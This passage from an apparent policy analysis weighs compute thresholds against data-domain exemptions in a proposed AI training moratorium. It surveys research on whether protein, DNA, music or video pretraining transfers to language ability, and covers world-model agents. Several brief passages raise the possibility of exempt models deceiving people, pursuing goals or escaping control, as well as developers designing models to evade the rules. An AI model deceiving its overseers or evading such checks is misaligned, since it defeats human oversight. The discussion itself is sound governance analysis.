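Under the EU's rule, a mistake about ESM3 has limited consequences. According to the European Commission, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test for and reduce dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. No provider needs permission to train a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Commission could not impose them before 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes an approach that relies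 mainly on technical discussions with companies, with formal powers in reserve. The lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August.

If the same test decided whether training was legal, a weather laboratory whose model failed it would have to give up the model rather than just document it, while a company whose model passed could build something its competitors were forbidden to build. Today a developer has little reason to redesign a model just to avoid some documentation. Under a moratorium, developers could gain enormously from making a general model that technically produces no language, and companies would assign their best engineers and lawyers to the task.

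A moratorium would also have to classify models earlier than the EU does, because it has to prevent the training itself. The European Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before a large pretraining run, but paragraph 20 depends on how many tasks the finished model performs well. The EU can wait for that result because its duties mostly concern models that reach the market and it can reclassify a model later. Under a moratorium, an official could accept a developer's promise that a speech transcriber will only transcribe, or refuse every large model that writes words and give up some useful ones. Either policy would need inspections during training to catch models that turned out to be more general than planned.

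A moratorium would have to drop some of the EU's exceptions. The AI Act doesn't apply to models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out those still in research or development before release. These exceptions are sensible in a law about products, but in a moratorium they would exempt the experiments that its supporters most want to stop. The guidelines also aren't legally binding, and the Commission promises to assess each case on its merits, but a company deciding whether a training run is a crime would need a firmer answer.

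## The case against both criteria

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 would pause work on AI systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*. That definition takes no account of training data or output, so nobody would have to decide whether protein sequences count as language. Other critics of the two criteria want an authority to judge each large training run separately. Some biosecurity experts think training data should matter, but as a reason for more control.

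### A limit on compute alone

The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules in place. From then on, developers and sellers of advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, and violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this penalty to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

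The sponsors' summary lists no exemption for scientific or specialised models. Casar nevertheless told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The limit is high enough to make his claim plausible. The largest ESM3 model took about a ninth of 10^25 operations, so the pause wouldn't affect a laboratory training a somewhat larger protein model.

The best argument for a compute limit with no exemptions is that people can dispute what any exemption covers. A developer who risks 20 years in prison can calculate a training run's operations in advance but can't predict whether a court will consider a code generator narrow. Without an exemption for science, no company gains anything by presenting a general model as a scientific one. The loss to science would also be small at first, because no biological model with a compute estimate in Epoch AI's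 database has reached 10^25 operations. Nobody has seen what a protein model of that size can do, and a supporter of a halt could reasonably want it to wait along with everything else.

A limit this high also allows many general models. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5×10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, two general language models from 2025. Developers could keep training models of that size during the pause, and better algorithms would make each generation more capable. To prevent this, legislators would have to lower the limit. If they lowered it threefold each year to keep pace with algorithms, in about two years it would fall to the amount of compute used to train ESM3. They would then have to stop the larger protein models or find another way to tell them from chatbots. A limit on compute alone therefore suits a short pause much better than one that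 might last for decades.

Besides limiting compute, the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", Roll Call reports. These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. The weapons clause might apply to a protein model far below the compute limit, and somebody would have to judge what that model can do.

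Even people who want to define advanced AI by compute disagree about the number. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, sets the threshold at 10^26, according to Congress Docket, and allows a different definition if Congress approves a rule from the Secretary of Energy. Hopkins (2025), in the talk *Governance Challenges of Biological AI Models*, advises legislators to put such numbers in regulations, which an agency can update fairly quickly, rather than in statutes. The question may stay theoretical for a while, because Sanders's bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, although several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it.

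### Permission for each large run

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would set a lower limit and let an international authority make exceptions. Article IV divides training by size and sets a separate limit for post-training (further training of an existing model).

| Type of training | What the draft treaty requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | A report in advance, written approval from inspectors, and monitoring |
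| Above 10^24 FLOP | A ban, unless the authority grants a carve-out |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | A ban, aimed at models that predate the treaty |

A developer in the middle band would have to give the authority all its training code, an estimate of the compute, and supervised access to all its training data. The authority could refuse the run if it couldn't see enough of the data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. They would also check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, because an unfamiliar method might indicate banned research. During training, the authority could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a halt if it saw worrying abilities or behaviour.

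Many scientific models would need neither approval nor a carve-out. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the smallest ESM3 took less than 10^22 FLOP, as did the largest of the ESM2 copies that Maiwald and colleagues trained. The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B would have needed approval, and the largest ESM3 would have needed a carve-out. The authority could grant carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general considered safe, but either the United States or China could veto them. A carve-out could permit a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

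These carve-outs depend on what a developer is trying to do, which is easier to lie about than training data or output. The treaty compensates by letting inspectors see what the developer actually does. The authority could stop a medical model that showed signs of planning, whereas a model that had passed a data test would remain exempt no matter how it developed. Yudkowsky and Hubinger both wanted some monitoring of this kind, as did MIRI in its note on medicine.

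Scher and colleagues also give a reason to distrust fixed definitions. They worry that if a treaty banned only machine learning, researchers might develop other kinds of AI that fell outside the definition. An exemption based on data or output would create a similar incentive to design around the definition, and a fixed rule would force the official to let the resulting model through.

The treaty's drafters would prefer to limit a system's abilities, but they limit training compute because nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training. They chose 10^24 because it was slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3×10^24, and because they didn't expect models trained with that much compute to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time. Supervision of the middle band should show how fast algorithms are improving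 despite the ban, so that the authority can lower the limits. In an emergency, the director-general could lower them immediately for thirty days.

The limit on post-training exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had published the weights of many of them. A treaty can't recall those models, but it can forbid large changes to them. An exempt protein model would raise the same problem, since its owner might later try to teach it English. The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would be too loose to prevent this, because each of the *Deep Ignorance* language models took only about 2.3×10^22 FLOP to train from scratch. A run of that size would still need the inspectors' approval, however.

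This flexibility leaves exemptions to officials' discretion. An American drug company would need a Chinese inspector's signature before it could train a mid-sized model, and a Chinese company would need an American's. The inspectors couldn't take data away, but either government could delay a rival's research on the pretext of caution. The treaty's drafters note that arms-control agreements often use numerical caps to avoid disputes over wording. The carve-outs have no such cap and rely instead on the director-general's opinion of what is safe.

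### When the data are the danger

In biosecurity, the type of training data has been a reason to watch a model more closely. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers to report large models to the US government. According to Longterm Wiki's *US Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the reporting threshold was 10^26 operations in general, but 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order after 15 months.

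That biological limit was a thousand times lower than the general one. ESM3, released while the order was in force, exceeded the biological limit about tenfold. A language model the size of gpt-oss-120B, trained with almost five times as much compute as ESM3, would have been far below the general limit. A data-domain exemption would instead permit the protein model and stop the language model. The two policies are compatible, though, because the order required only a report. A moratorium could let the laboratory train its protein model and still require it to notify the government.

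*Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the stricter limit to the worry that people could misuse biological tools to design new pathogens or toxins, or to evade measures meant to detect them. It adds that the US government owns, helps fund or otherwise supports many of the large databases that these tools learn from. That gives officials some influence over the data as well as the models.

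Not all biosecurity experts think a large protein model is alarming in itself. In *AI and biosecurity* (Science, August 2024), Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues proposed a narrower rule. They would require an independent evaluation before release only for models trained with very large compute on very large amounts of biological data, and for models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that few people can obtain. For the first group, they suggest a threshold of 10^26 operations. They thought trying to control a much larger share of AI research would probably do more harm than good. Under their rule, ESM3's size alone would not have triggered an evaluation.

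A later paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), proposes controlling the sensitive data directly. It sorts biological data into five levels by how much they might help a model acquire dangerous abilities. The vast majority of biological data fall in the lowest level, which has no restrictions. The higher levels cover certain data about viruses, and access becomes stricter as the risk of a pandemic increases. At the top two levels, researchers would bring their code to a secure computing facility instead of downloading the data, and the facility could stop them from taking away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material. An independent board would write the rules, which would apply only to newly created data.

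The evidence for this approach comes partly from models whose developers left viruses out of the training data. ESM3 did worse on tests involving viruses when it was trained without viral proteins. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. It was poor at predicting the effects of changes in human viruses, but improved when researchers later fine-tuned it on them. Maiwald and colleagues found much the same in ESM2, where undoing a filter cost less than $80 in chip time. If the computing is that cheap, control over the data may be the only lasting part of the safeguard.

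The five levels depend on the assumption that data mostly produce abilities related to what the data describe, which Bloomfield and colleagues say needs more testing. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive, without the more sensitive measurements that the higher levels protect. If large models can work out the rest from ordinary data, the levels would need revision. The data-domain criterion has the same weakness, because keeping language out of the training data does little good if a model can develop the worrying abilities from what remains.

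The biosecurity case shows that non-linguistic data can be harmful. The data-domain criterion is easier to repair than the output-modality criterion, because legislators can leave the riskiest pathogen data off the list of exempt domains. A protein model uses the same twenty amino acids to write a laundry enzyme and a viral protein, so an inspector can't tell from its list of output tokens which of them it designs well.

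Testing the finished model instead is hard. Hopkins points out that testing a biological model might create new hazardous information, whereas testers of a language model mostly look for information that already exists. Confirming the result can require laboratory work, which risks accidents. A model may also seem harmless until somebody combines its output with that of another model. Hopkins therefore suggests assessing some biological models before development, and a rule about data is one of the few that officials can apply that early.

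### What the defenders can answer

People who prefer fixed criteria can find support in the 2026 proposal on pathogen data by Bloomfield and colleagues, which describes problems with the American committees that already oversee research. Committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to consider a request. Scientists complain that some decisions look arbitrary, and find them difficult or impossible to appeal. Members of research ethics boards regularly have to weigh the costs and benefits of studies far outside their expertise. For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues want objective rules that treat like cases alike, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal.

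Predictability matters a lot to a laboratory that has to hire people and book computing time long before a large run starts. If the law exempts models trained only on protein sequences, the laboratory can check its own dataset to see whether its model qualifies. Under the draft treaty, it would have to persuade the authority that its work was safe, and either government could still object. Large companies could afford to lobby for an exemption, while a university group might train a smaller model instead. Deadlines and appeals would reduce the delay but would not clarify what "safe" means.

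Fixed criteria would also protect scientific research as the compute limit fell. Once the limit dropped below the compute needed to train useful scientific models, a rule with no exemptions would block them regardless of what they could do. A data-domain exemption would let that research continue while the limit on general models kept falling.

The same predictability would help a company that wanted to cheat, because it could read the test and design a model to pass. An inspector with discretion can refuse a model that satisfies the wording but defeats the purpose. Defenders of fixed criteria have no complete answer to this, but the draft treaty suggests a compromise. Its authority could presume approval for every model that passes a data-domain test, while keeping the right to inspect the training run and stop it. A laboratory would know in advance to expect a permit, but would lose it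 if it started adding English to the training data. This seems safer than an automatic exemption and fairer than leaving each decision to a director-general.

How much an official should rely on such a presumption depends on several questions of fact, on which the critics and defenders disagree:

- Does training on proteins, weather or video build abilities that carry over to language? If it doesn't, a limit on compute alone stops large scientific models and gains little except simplicity.
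- Could a model that never learned language pursue goals, understand its own situation or deceive people? If it could, inspectors would need to watch exempt models about as closely as any others.
- How much would it cost to teach an exempt model language, or connect it to a model that already has it, and would inspectors notice?
- Do dangerous abilities come mainly from data about the same subject? Both the data-domain criterion and the controls on pathogen data assume that they do.
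- Can inspectors recognise a dangerous model partway through its training? The treaty's power to halt a run is worth little if they can't.
- How much would medicine and weather forecasting lose if nobody could train a scientific model above 10^24 FLOP?

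## Whether non-language training builds abilities that carry over to language

The data-domain criterion depends on the assumption that what a network learns from protein or weather data applies only to that subject. This could be wrong in three ways. The network might develop internal parts that match, copy or keep track of symbols, whatever the symbols stand for. It might learn new material faster, so that its owner needs less English text to turn it into a chatbot. Or it might acquire knowledge of the world beyond its subject, including facts about people and computers. Most experiments measure only how much easier language becomes to learn, so researchers have to infer why.

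### Piano music before Spanish

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, tested on Spanish a set of LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads a sequence one token at a time. Some were first trained on 172 hours of classical piano, written out as notes and volumes, and others on Java code, a human language or words in random order. The researchers then froze the core of each network and trained only its vocabulary on Spanish. The network could learn which Spanish words resemble each other, but any skill at connecting them had to come from the earlier training.

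They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is still choosing between at each point, so lower is better. Networks trained first on random words scored 493, on piano music 256, on code 139, on English 85, and on Spanish, the test language, 52. Music therefore helped a good deal, but every human language they tried helped more than music or code.

Two artificial datasets suggest why. Both consisted of numbers that each appeared twice, like an opening and a closing bracket. In one, the pairs nested inside each other, and in the other they could cross. Both gave a perplexity of about 170. A list of paired numbers contains no facts, so the networks can only have learned to look back for a partner, which is general pattern machinery. (The data weren't wholly free of Spanish, since the researchers copied the frequencies of the numbers, and in the crossing version the distances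 between partners, from Spanish text.)

Nomura (2026), in *Listen and Chant Before You Read*, got a similar result with transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. Models trained first on piano music and then on poetry had 5.5% lower perplexity on prose than models without that earlier training. The largest model had about 400,000 weights, so the result may not carry over to models with billions.

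### Proteins before English

The experiment closest to the official's problem is in Chiang and Lee's *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language* (2020). They trained transformers with 110 million weights on various kinds of data, including 36 million tokens of amino-acid sequences. They then fine-tuned every weight on eight English tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

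| Data before the English tasks | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.54 |
| Amino-acid sequences | 0.55 |
| Java code | 0.56 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 |
| Artificial nested pairs | 0.66 |
| Kannada, a language of southern India | 0.67 |
| English | 0.72 |

Training on protein sequences barely helped a model learn English afterwards, and helped slightly less than training on random tokens. Training on nested pairs of tokens, which have no meaning, closed two thirds of the gap between no prior training and prior training on English.

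The protein model may have scored poorly because proteins use about 25 letters while the English tasks use some 30,000 tokens, which left most of its vocabulary untrained. Chiang and Lee tested this with nested pairs that used only 50 tokens. The score fell to 0.54 but recovered to 0.62 when they copied the trained vocabulary entries over the untrained ones. The same change did not help the protein model, so the problem seems to be the protein data rather than the size of the alphabet.

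This result supports the data-domain criterion, but the experiment was very small. Chiang and Lee used one random seed per task, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.03 could easily be noise. ESM3's training set had over 20,000 times as many amino-acid and other tokens as theirs. A network trained on so few proteins may not have learned enough for anything useful to carry over to language.

### Language before proteins

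People who think that transfer is easy often cite an experiment that tested transfer from language to other kinds of data. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) took GPT-2, which had learned only from text, and froze nearly all of it. They trained only the input and output layers and a few other weights, typically less than 0.1% of the total, on tasks such as recognising images and sorting proteins by how they fold. On the protein task, the frozen language model chose the right fold out of 1,195 for 12.7% of proteins, compared with 9.3% for a frozen network with random weights and 9% for a published transformer trained entirely on the task. Lu and colleagues concluded that the model had learned computations that don't depend on the type of data.

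Four months later, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, reran four of the seven tasks, though not the protein one. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Lu and colleagues had mostly used a single value, which worked badly for the networks that weren't frozen. With better values, freezing lost its advantage. On the hardest image task, the frozen language model scored 54.7%, a network trained from scratch 62.0%, and a language model with all its weights free to change 67.8%. Training on text therefore helped with images, but only when further training could change the whole network.

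Help from language to images or proteins is also weak evidence of help in the opposite direction. Two recent papers find that transfer is lopsided. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (August 2026) held the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text, and every measure of visual understanding improved. Learning to generate images had no clear effect on other abilities. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) estimates that audio helps slightly with text, but the uncertainty is several times the size of the estimate, so the paper treats audio as having no effect on text. This asymmetry would make sense if people write about what they see and hear, but sound recordings contain very little of the information found in text.

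### Warming up on brackets and automata

Since 2025, researchers have looked for non-language data that makes language easier for a model to learn. They train the model on this data before the usual pretraining, and call the method pre-pretraining. This is close to the most favourable case for transfer, because they choose the data to help with language rather than because anyone needs a model of it.

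In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a billion weights on about 30 million tokens of brackets, then on English web pages. Every bracket had to close, but pairs could cross, as in "([)]". The model needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to match one trained only on English, 33% fewer than the 1.63 billion the English-only model needed. Training on random strings first made the model worse, so the structure of the bracket strings mattered.

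Hu and colleagues also looked for the cause. In a smaller model, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for processing brackets. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use.) After the model had learned English, they switched off the other half. The model did better on English than when they switched off a random half, which is direct evidence that it had reused the heads it relied on for brackets.

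In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on grids of coloured cells before training them on text. Each cell changes according to its neighbours, and every sequence of grids followed a new random rule, so a model could predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones. After this warm-up on 164 million tokens, a model with 3 billion weights was trained on 98 billion tokens of web pages. Compared with the same model without the warm-up, it reached the same result 1.6 times as fast and finished with a perplexity about 6% lower. The automata warm-up also worked better than a warm-up on ten times as much English text.

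The benefit was smaller on tasks that people care about. In a model half that size, the share of school maths problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, likewise found that training on music, artificial grammars and automata made text easier to predict but didn't consistently improve scores on language tests, and that extra language data worked better.

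The largest saving in web text comes from *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), which used sequences from simple algorithms, such as one that merges two lists and removes the duplicates. Training on 2.1 million tokens of these sequences replaced 45% of the 655 million tokens of web text that a small model otherwise needed.

These gains may be an artefact of short training runs. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) compared brackets, automata, code and reference data with plain text at equal total compute, including a run of 50 billion tokens on a model with 881 million weights, and found that plain text was never worse. The earlier gains depended on how researchers had set the network's random starting weights. When the warm-up was added to the full language budget, it helped at first, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens of text, and the models lost what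 they had learned in the warm-up.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) takes the other side, using a model with 3 billion weights and up to 100 billion tokens of text. Lee and colleagues had also compared their automata with a specially designed set of starting weights and still found a benefit. The dispute is unresolved, and the trouble over learning rates in 2021 is a reason not to trust either side's exact numbers. It is fairly clear that the effect, if it lasts, reduces the amount of language training needed but doesn't replace it.

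### Learning a rule from a strand of DNA

A chatbot can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and many researchers have thought that it depends on peculiarities of human language. Here is a small example in the letters of DNA:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| AACA | CCAC |
| CACC | ACAA |
| ACCA | ? |

The rule is to swap A and C, so the answer is CAAC. This rule has no biological meaning, so a model can't have memorised it from genomes. The model has to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a string it hasn't seen.

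In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave puzzles of this kind to Evo 2, the DNA model, and to Qwen3, a family of language models. They wrote 100 rules for strings of eight symbols, such as reversing a string or reporting which symbol is more common. They encoded the strings as DNA letters for Evo 2 and as digits for Qwen3, assigning the symbols at random each time. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount whenever the number of examples doubled. With 128 examples, the two larger versions of Evo 2 got over 40% of the answers right, and the largest Qwen3 model they tested got about 35%. Evo 2 and Qwen3 both did better than a program that always repeats the most common output.

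The largest Evo 2 model took 2.25×10^24 FLOP to train, so it would need an exemption from a 10^24 FLOP limit. Nobody trained it to solve puzzles. An official who permits a DNA model on the assumption that it can only work with DNA would therefore be wrong, at least in principle.

The ability is modest. There are only 256 possible strings of eight symbols, so 128 examples cover half of them. A person would spot the swapping rule after two or three examples, but even after 128, Evo 2 applied it correctly in only five trials out of eight. The version with 40 billion weights was hardly better than the one with 7 billion, so a larger model might not improve much on this. The comparison also doesn't show that DNA is better training than text, because Qwen3 usually failed even to copy a string in this format, though it does so easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. Breslow and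 colleagues call their result an existence proof and leave the wider comparison to others.

### Do all models end up with the same picture of the world?

The most ambitious argument for transfer is that all good models converge on the same internal description of reality, whatever data they start from. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) present this idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and similar inputs get similar lists. An image model might place photographs of a beagle and a wolf close together and a photograph of a teapot far away. A language model that has never seen a picture may do the same with the captions. Huh and colleagues found that these distances match more closely between image and language models as the models get larger.

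*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) extends the claim to models of molecules, materials and proteins, which an exemption would protect. It finds that their representations are significantly aligned and become more so as the models improve. If that trend had no limit, a sufficiently good protein model would represent much of the world as a chatbot does, and a rule about training data would only delay the problem.

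Critics doubt that the measurements mean this much. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes the evidence. As summarised in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the objection is that larger models offer more room for chance correlations, which can look like agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with up to 72 billion weights on a standard similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. Trained models scored 0.612, but untrained models with random weights scored 0.864, so much of the similarity must come from the models' shared design.

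Not everyone accepts the criticism. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", though it adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging towards. That disagreement is what matters for an exemption. Models of proteins and crystals could represent matter in exactly the same way, because physics constrains both, and still contain no information about people's passwords, which the physics in a protein database doesn't determine.

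Experiments that connect a DNA model to a language model point to the same conclusion. *Inter-Model Semantic Hub* (2026) links the two without training either one, which suggests that their representations have something in common. But the improvement came mainly from the DNA model identifying which known human gene a sequence belonged to. The language model then supplied what it had already learned about that gene from text, so the knowledge that people would call general came from the language model.

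### Which kind of transfer would be dangerous

None of these experiments found that models gained knowledge of the world from non-language data. Such knowledge would be the worst thing to carry over, because the subjects that worry MIRI most, such as programming and human psychology, mostly consist of it. An exempt model that acquired it from proteins would make the data-domain criterion fail even if its owner followed the rules. The most useful warm-up data were brackets, automata and paired numbers, which contain no knowledge of people, so the gains need another explanation.

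A general ability to find patterns does seem to transfer to language, and it can also develop in models trained on DNA. By itself, it makes a model better at finding rules in the data it is given. That could make a scientific model more useful within its field, and more hazardous if misused, but it doesn't give the model the knowledge that it has an owner. For people who fear loss of control, the main reason to worry about this ability is that it could help a model make the inferences about the wider world that MIRI expects from a sufficiently capable medical AI.

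Faster learning isn't dangerous until somebody adds language, so it matters mainly for resistance to evasion.

### How large the head start would be

The savings in language training can be put side by side.

| Experiment | Data before language | Size of the language run | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Crossing brackets | 1.6 billion tokens | 33% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Output of simple algorithms | 655 million tokens | 45% |
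| Lee and colleagues | Cellular automata | 98 billion tokens | 38% |
| *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* | Brackets, automata, code, reference data | Up to 50 billion tokens | None at equal compute |

In the earlier example, a company uses 5×10^24 FLOP to train an exempt model and then 10^22 to train it on English. At the highest figure, 45%, the English stage would be worth as much as 1.8×10^22 FLOP of ordinary language training, because 10^22 is 55% of that. The exempt run would therefore have added the equivalent of 8×10^21 FLOP of language training, which is less than 0.2% of the compute it used.

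To match a language model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a company would still need 5.5×10^23 FLOP for the language stage. That is more than five times the post-training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. On the sixteen H100 chips in MIRI's example, the language stage would take about 13 months, compared with two years for the full 10^24 FLOP.

The company also wouldn't need an exemption to get this head start. The automata warm-up for the model with 3 billion weights took about 3×10^18 FLOP by the rule of thumb, or three minutes on those sixteen chips, and no proposed limit would prohibit a run that small. An exempt run would therefore help an evader only if training on trillions of protein tokens provided something that the automata warm-up doesn't.

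A large exempt model may even be an awkward starting point for a language model. Developers commonly train language models on about 20 tokens of text per weight. At that ratio, a model the size of ESM3, with 98 billion weights, would take nearly 2 trillion tokens and about 1.2×10^24 FLOP, slightly more than ESM3's own training took. With only 10^22 FLOP, the company could train the model on about 17 billion tokens, or one for every six weights. An evader would do better to plan for a smaller model from the start and train it on more scientific data.

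A saving of 45% is probably too high an estimate for proteins, because it comes from data that researchers chose for its benefit to language, and the one direct test with amino acids found almost no benefit. But it could also be too low, because the warm-ups were a tiny fraction of each training run, while most of an exempt model's training would come before any English. Hu and colleagues found that the benefit of brackets peaked early and that further training on them did harm. Lee and colleagues found that the benefit leveled off with automata whose cells had ten or more possible states, but with two states it was still growing when they stopped. A very large scientific run might therefore give a much larger saving, but on present evidence that seems unlikely, and a regulator could reasonably plan for a saving of less than half.

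Those figures also apply only to the kinds of data that the researchers tried. None of the experiments began with weather records or medical scans. Video, which shows people and their surroundings, may give very different results.

### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment is to teach English to scientific models of increasing size and see whether scientific training saves more language training in the larger ones. Evo 2 would be a good subject because its three versions span the relevant range of training compute. By the rule of thumb, the smallest took about 6×10^21 FLOP and the middle one about 10^23, and the largest is over the treaty's limit.

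Researchers would continue training each version of Evo 2 on English and compare it with two networks of the same design, one starting from random weights and the other from a brief automata warm-up. They would have to tune the learning rate and starting weights separately for each, or the result would be open to the same objections as before. If Evo 2's DNA training reduced the English training needed by about as much as the automata warm-up did at every size, the data-domain criterion would have passed its most important test. If the reduction rose from, say, 10% in the smallest version to 70% in the largest, developers could do most of the work of building a chatbot under an exemption for DNA.

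The same runs could help show what transferred. A general improvement in pattern recognition should make all kinds of text easier to predict, from novels to court rulings, while knowledge of biology should help mainly with text about biology. The most worrying result would be an advantage on questions about human motives or computer networks that is larger than the general improvement explains.

At 20 tokens per weight, training the middle version on English once would take about 6×10^21 FLOP, or four days on sixteen H100 chips. The largest version would need about 1.9×10^23 FLOP, or 20 weeks on the same chips. That is little compute compared with the training runs that the result would help to regulate, but it exceeds the draft treaty's limit on post-training. Researchers would have to train this DNA model on English before a moratorium began, or get special permission.

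## Whether video, robot and simulation data can produce general ability

Video, robot recordings and simulated worlds, unlike protein sequences, show people, tools, causes and plans, and some well-funded researchers expect such data to lead to general AI. The data appear to contain no language, so if a data-domain criterion exempted everything except language, those researchers could train models of any size during a moratorium.

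### How a network learns from video and plans with it

A world model is a network that predicts how a situation will change. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks of it as a way for an AI agent to foresee the effects of its actions, according to O'Brien's (2026) AP article *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*.

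LeCun's former team at Meta built one in two stages. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first cut over a million hours of internet video into small blocks, hid some of them and trained a network to fill the gaps, much as ESM2 fills gaps in a protein. The network predicts a list of numbers summarising each hidden block, rather than the block's pixels. The penalty is the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual numbers. If the prediction is (0.2, 0.7) and the actual summary is (0.1, 0.9), the penalty is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The real lists have over a thousand numbers. Summaries can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of every blade of grass, and keep what matters, such as the path of a moving ball.

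This network can't yet act, because nothing in the video tells it which movements cause which changes. So the team froze it and trained a second network on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the position of the arm's gripper at each moment. The second network takes the current summary and a proposed movement and predicts the next summary. Planning then works like this:

1. A person supplies a photograph of the goal, such as a cup standing on a plate, and the first network summarises it.
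2. A program proposes 800 movements at random, and the second network predicts the result of each.
3. The program keeps the movements whose predicted results are closest to the goal, tries variations on them, and repeats this several times.
4. The robot makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

The robot needs no instructions in words and no reward for success. Each movement takes about 16 seconds to plan.

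### From watching to acting

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in its training data. It picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. A competing robot model, whose training began with over a million recorded robot demonstrations, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box.

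However, the researchers did much of the planning themselves. For each of these tasks, they supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. They also tried different camera positions until they found one that worked. The system planned only one movement ahead in these trials. Planning further ahead is difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

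Another of its results is more relevant to a moratorium. The researchers used recordings of people cooking to train a small classifier, on top of the video network, to predict what the cook would do one second later. Averaged over kinds of action, the classifier's top five guesses included the right one 39.7% of the time. The previous best system, which relied on a language model with 8 billion weights, scored 27.6%. Predicting a cook's next action is far from manipulating people, but it is a simple case of the human modeling that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out of AI systems, and a protein model has no comparable ability.

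In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tried a much longer task: finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft, where players gather materials and make tools. This takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play and had no access to the game during training. It first learned to predict the next frames from the previous ones and the player's actions, then to copy what players did in each of 20 tasks and predict when they would succeed. Finally, it practised by trial and error inside its own predicted video.

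In 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. Hafner and colleagues also built an agent from Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images with far more data and compute, and it made the pickaxe in 11% of games. The world model also did better than Gemma 3 when both only copied human players, so Dreamer 4's extra practice doesn't explain the whole difference. For this game, learning to predict the video prepared an agent better than general training on text and images.

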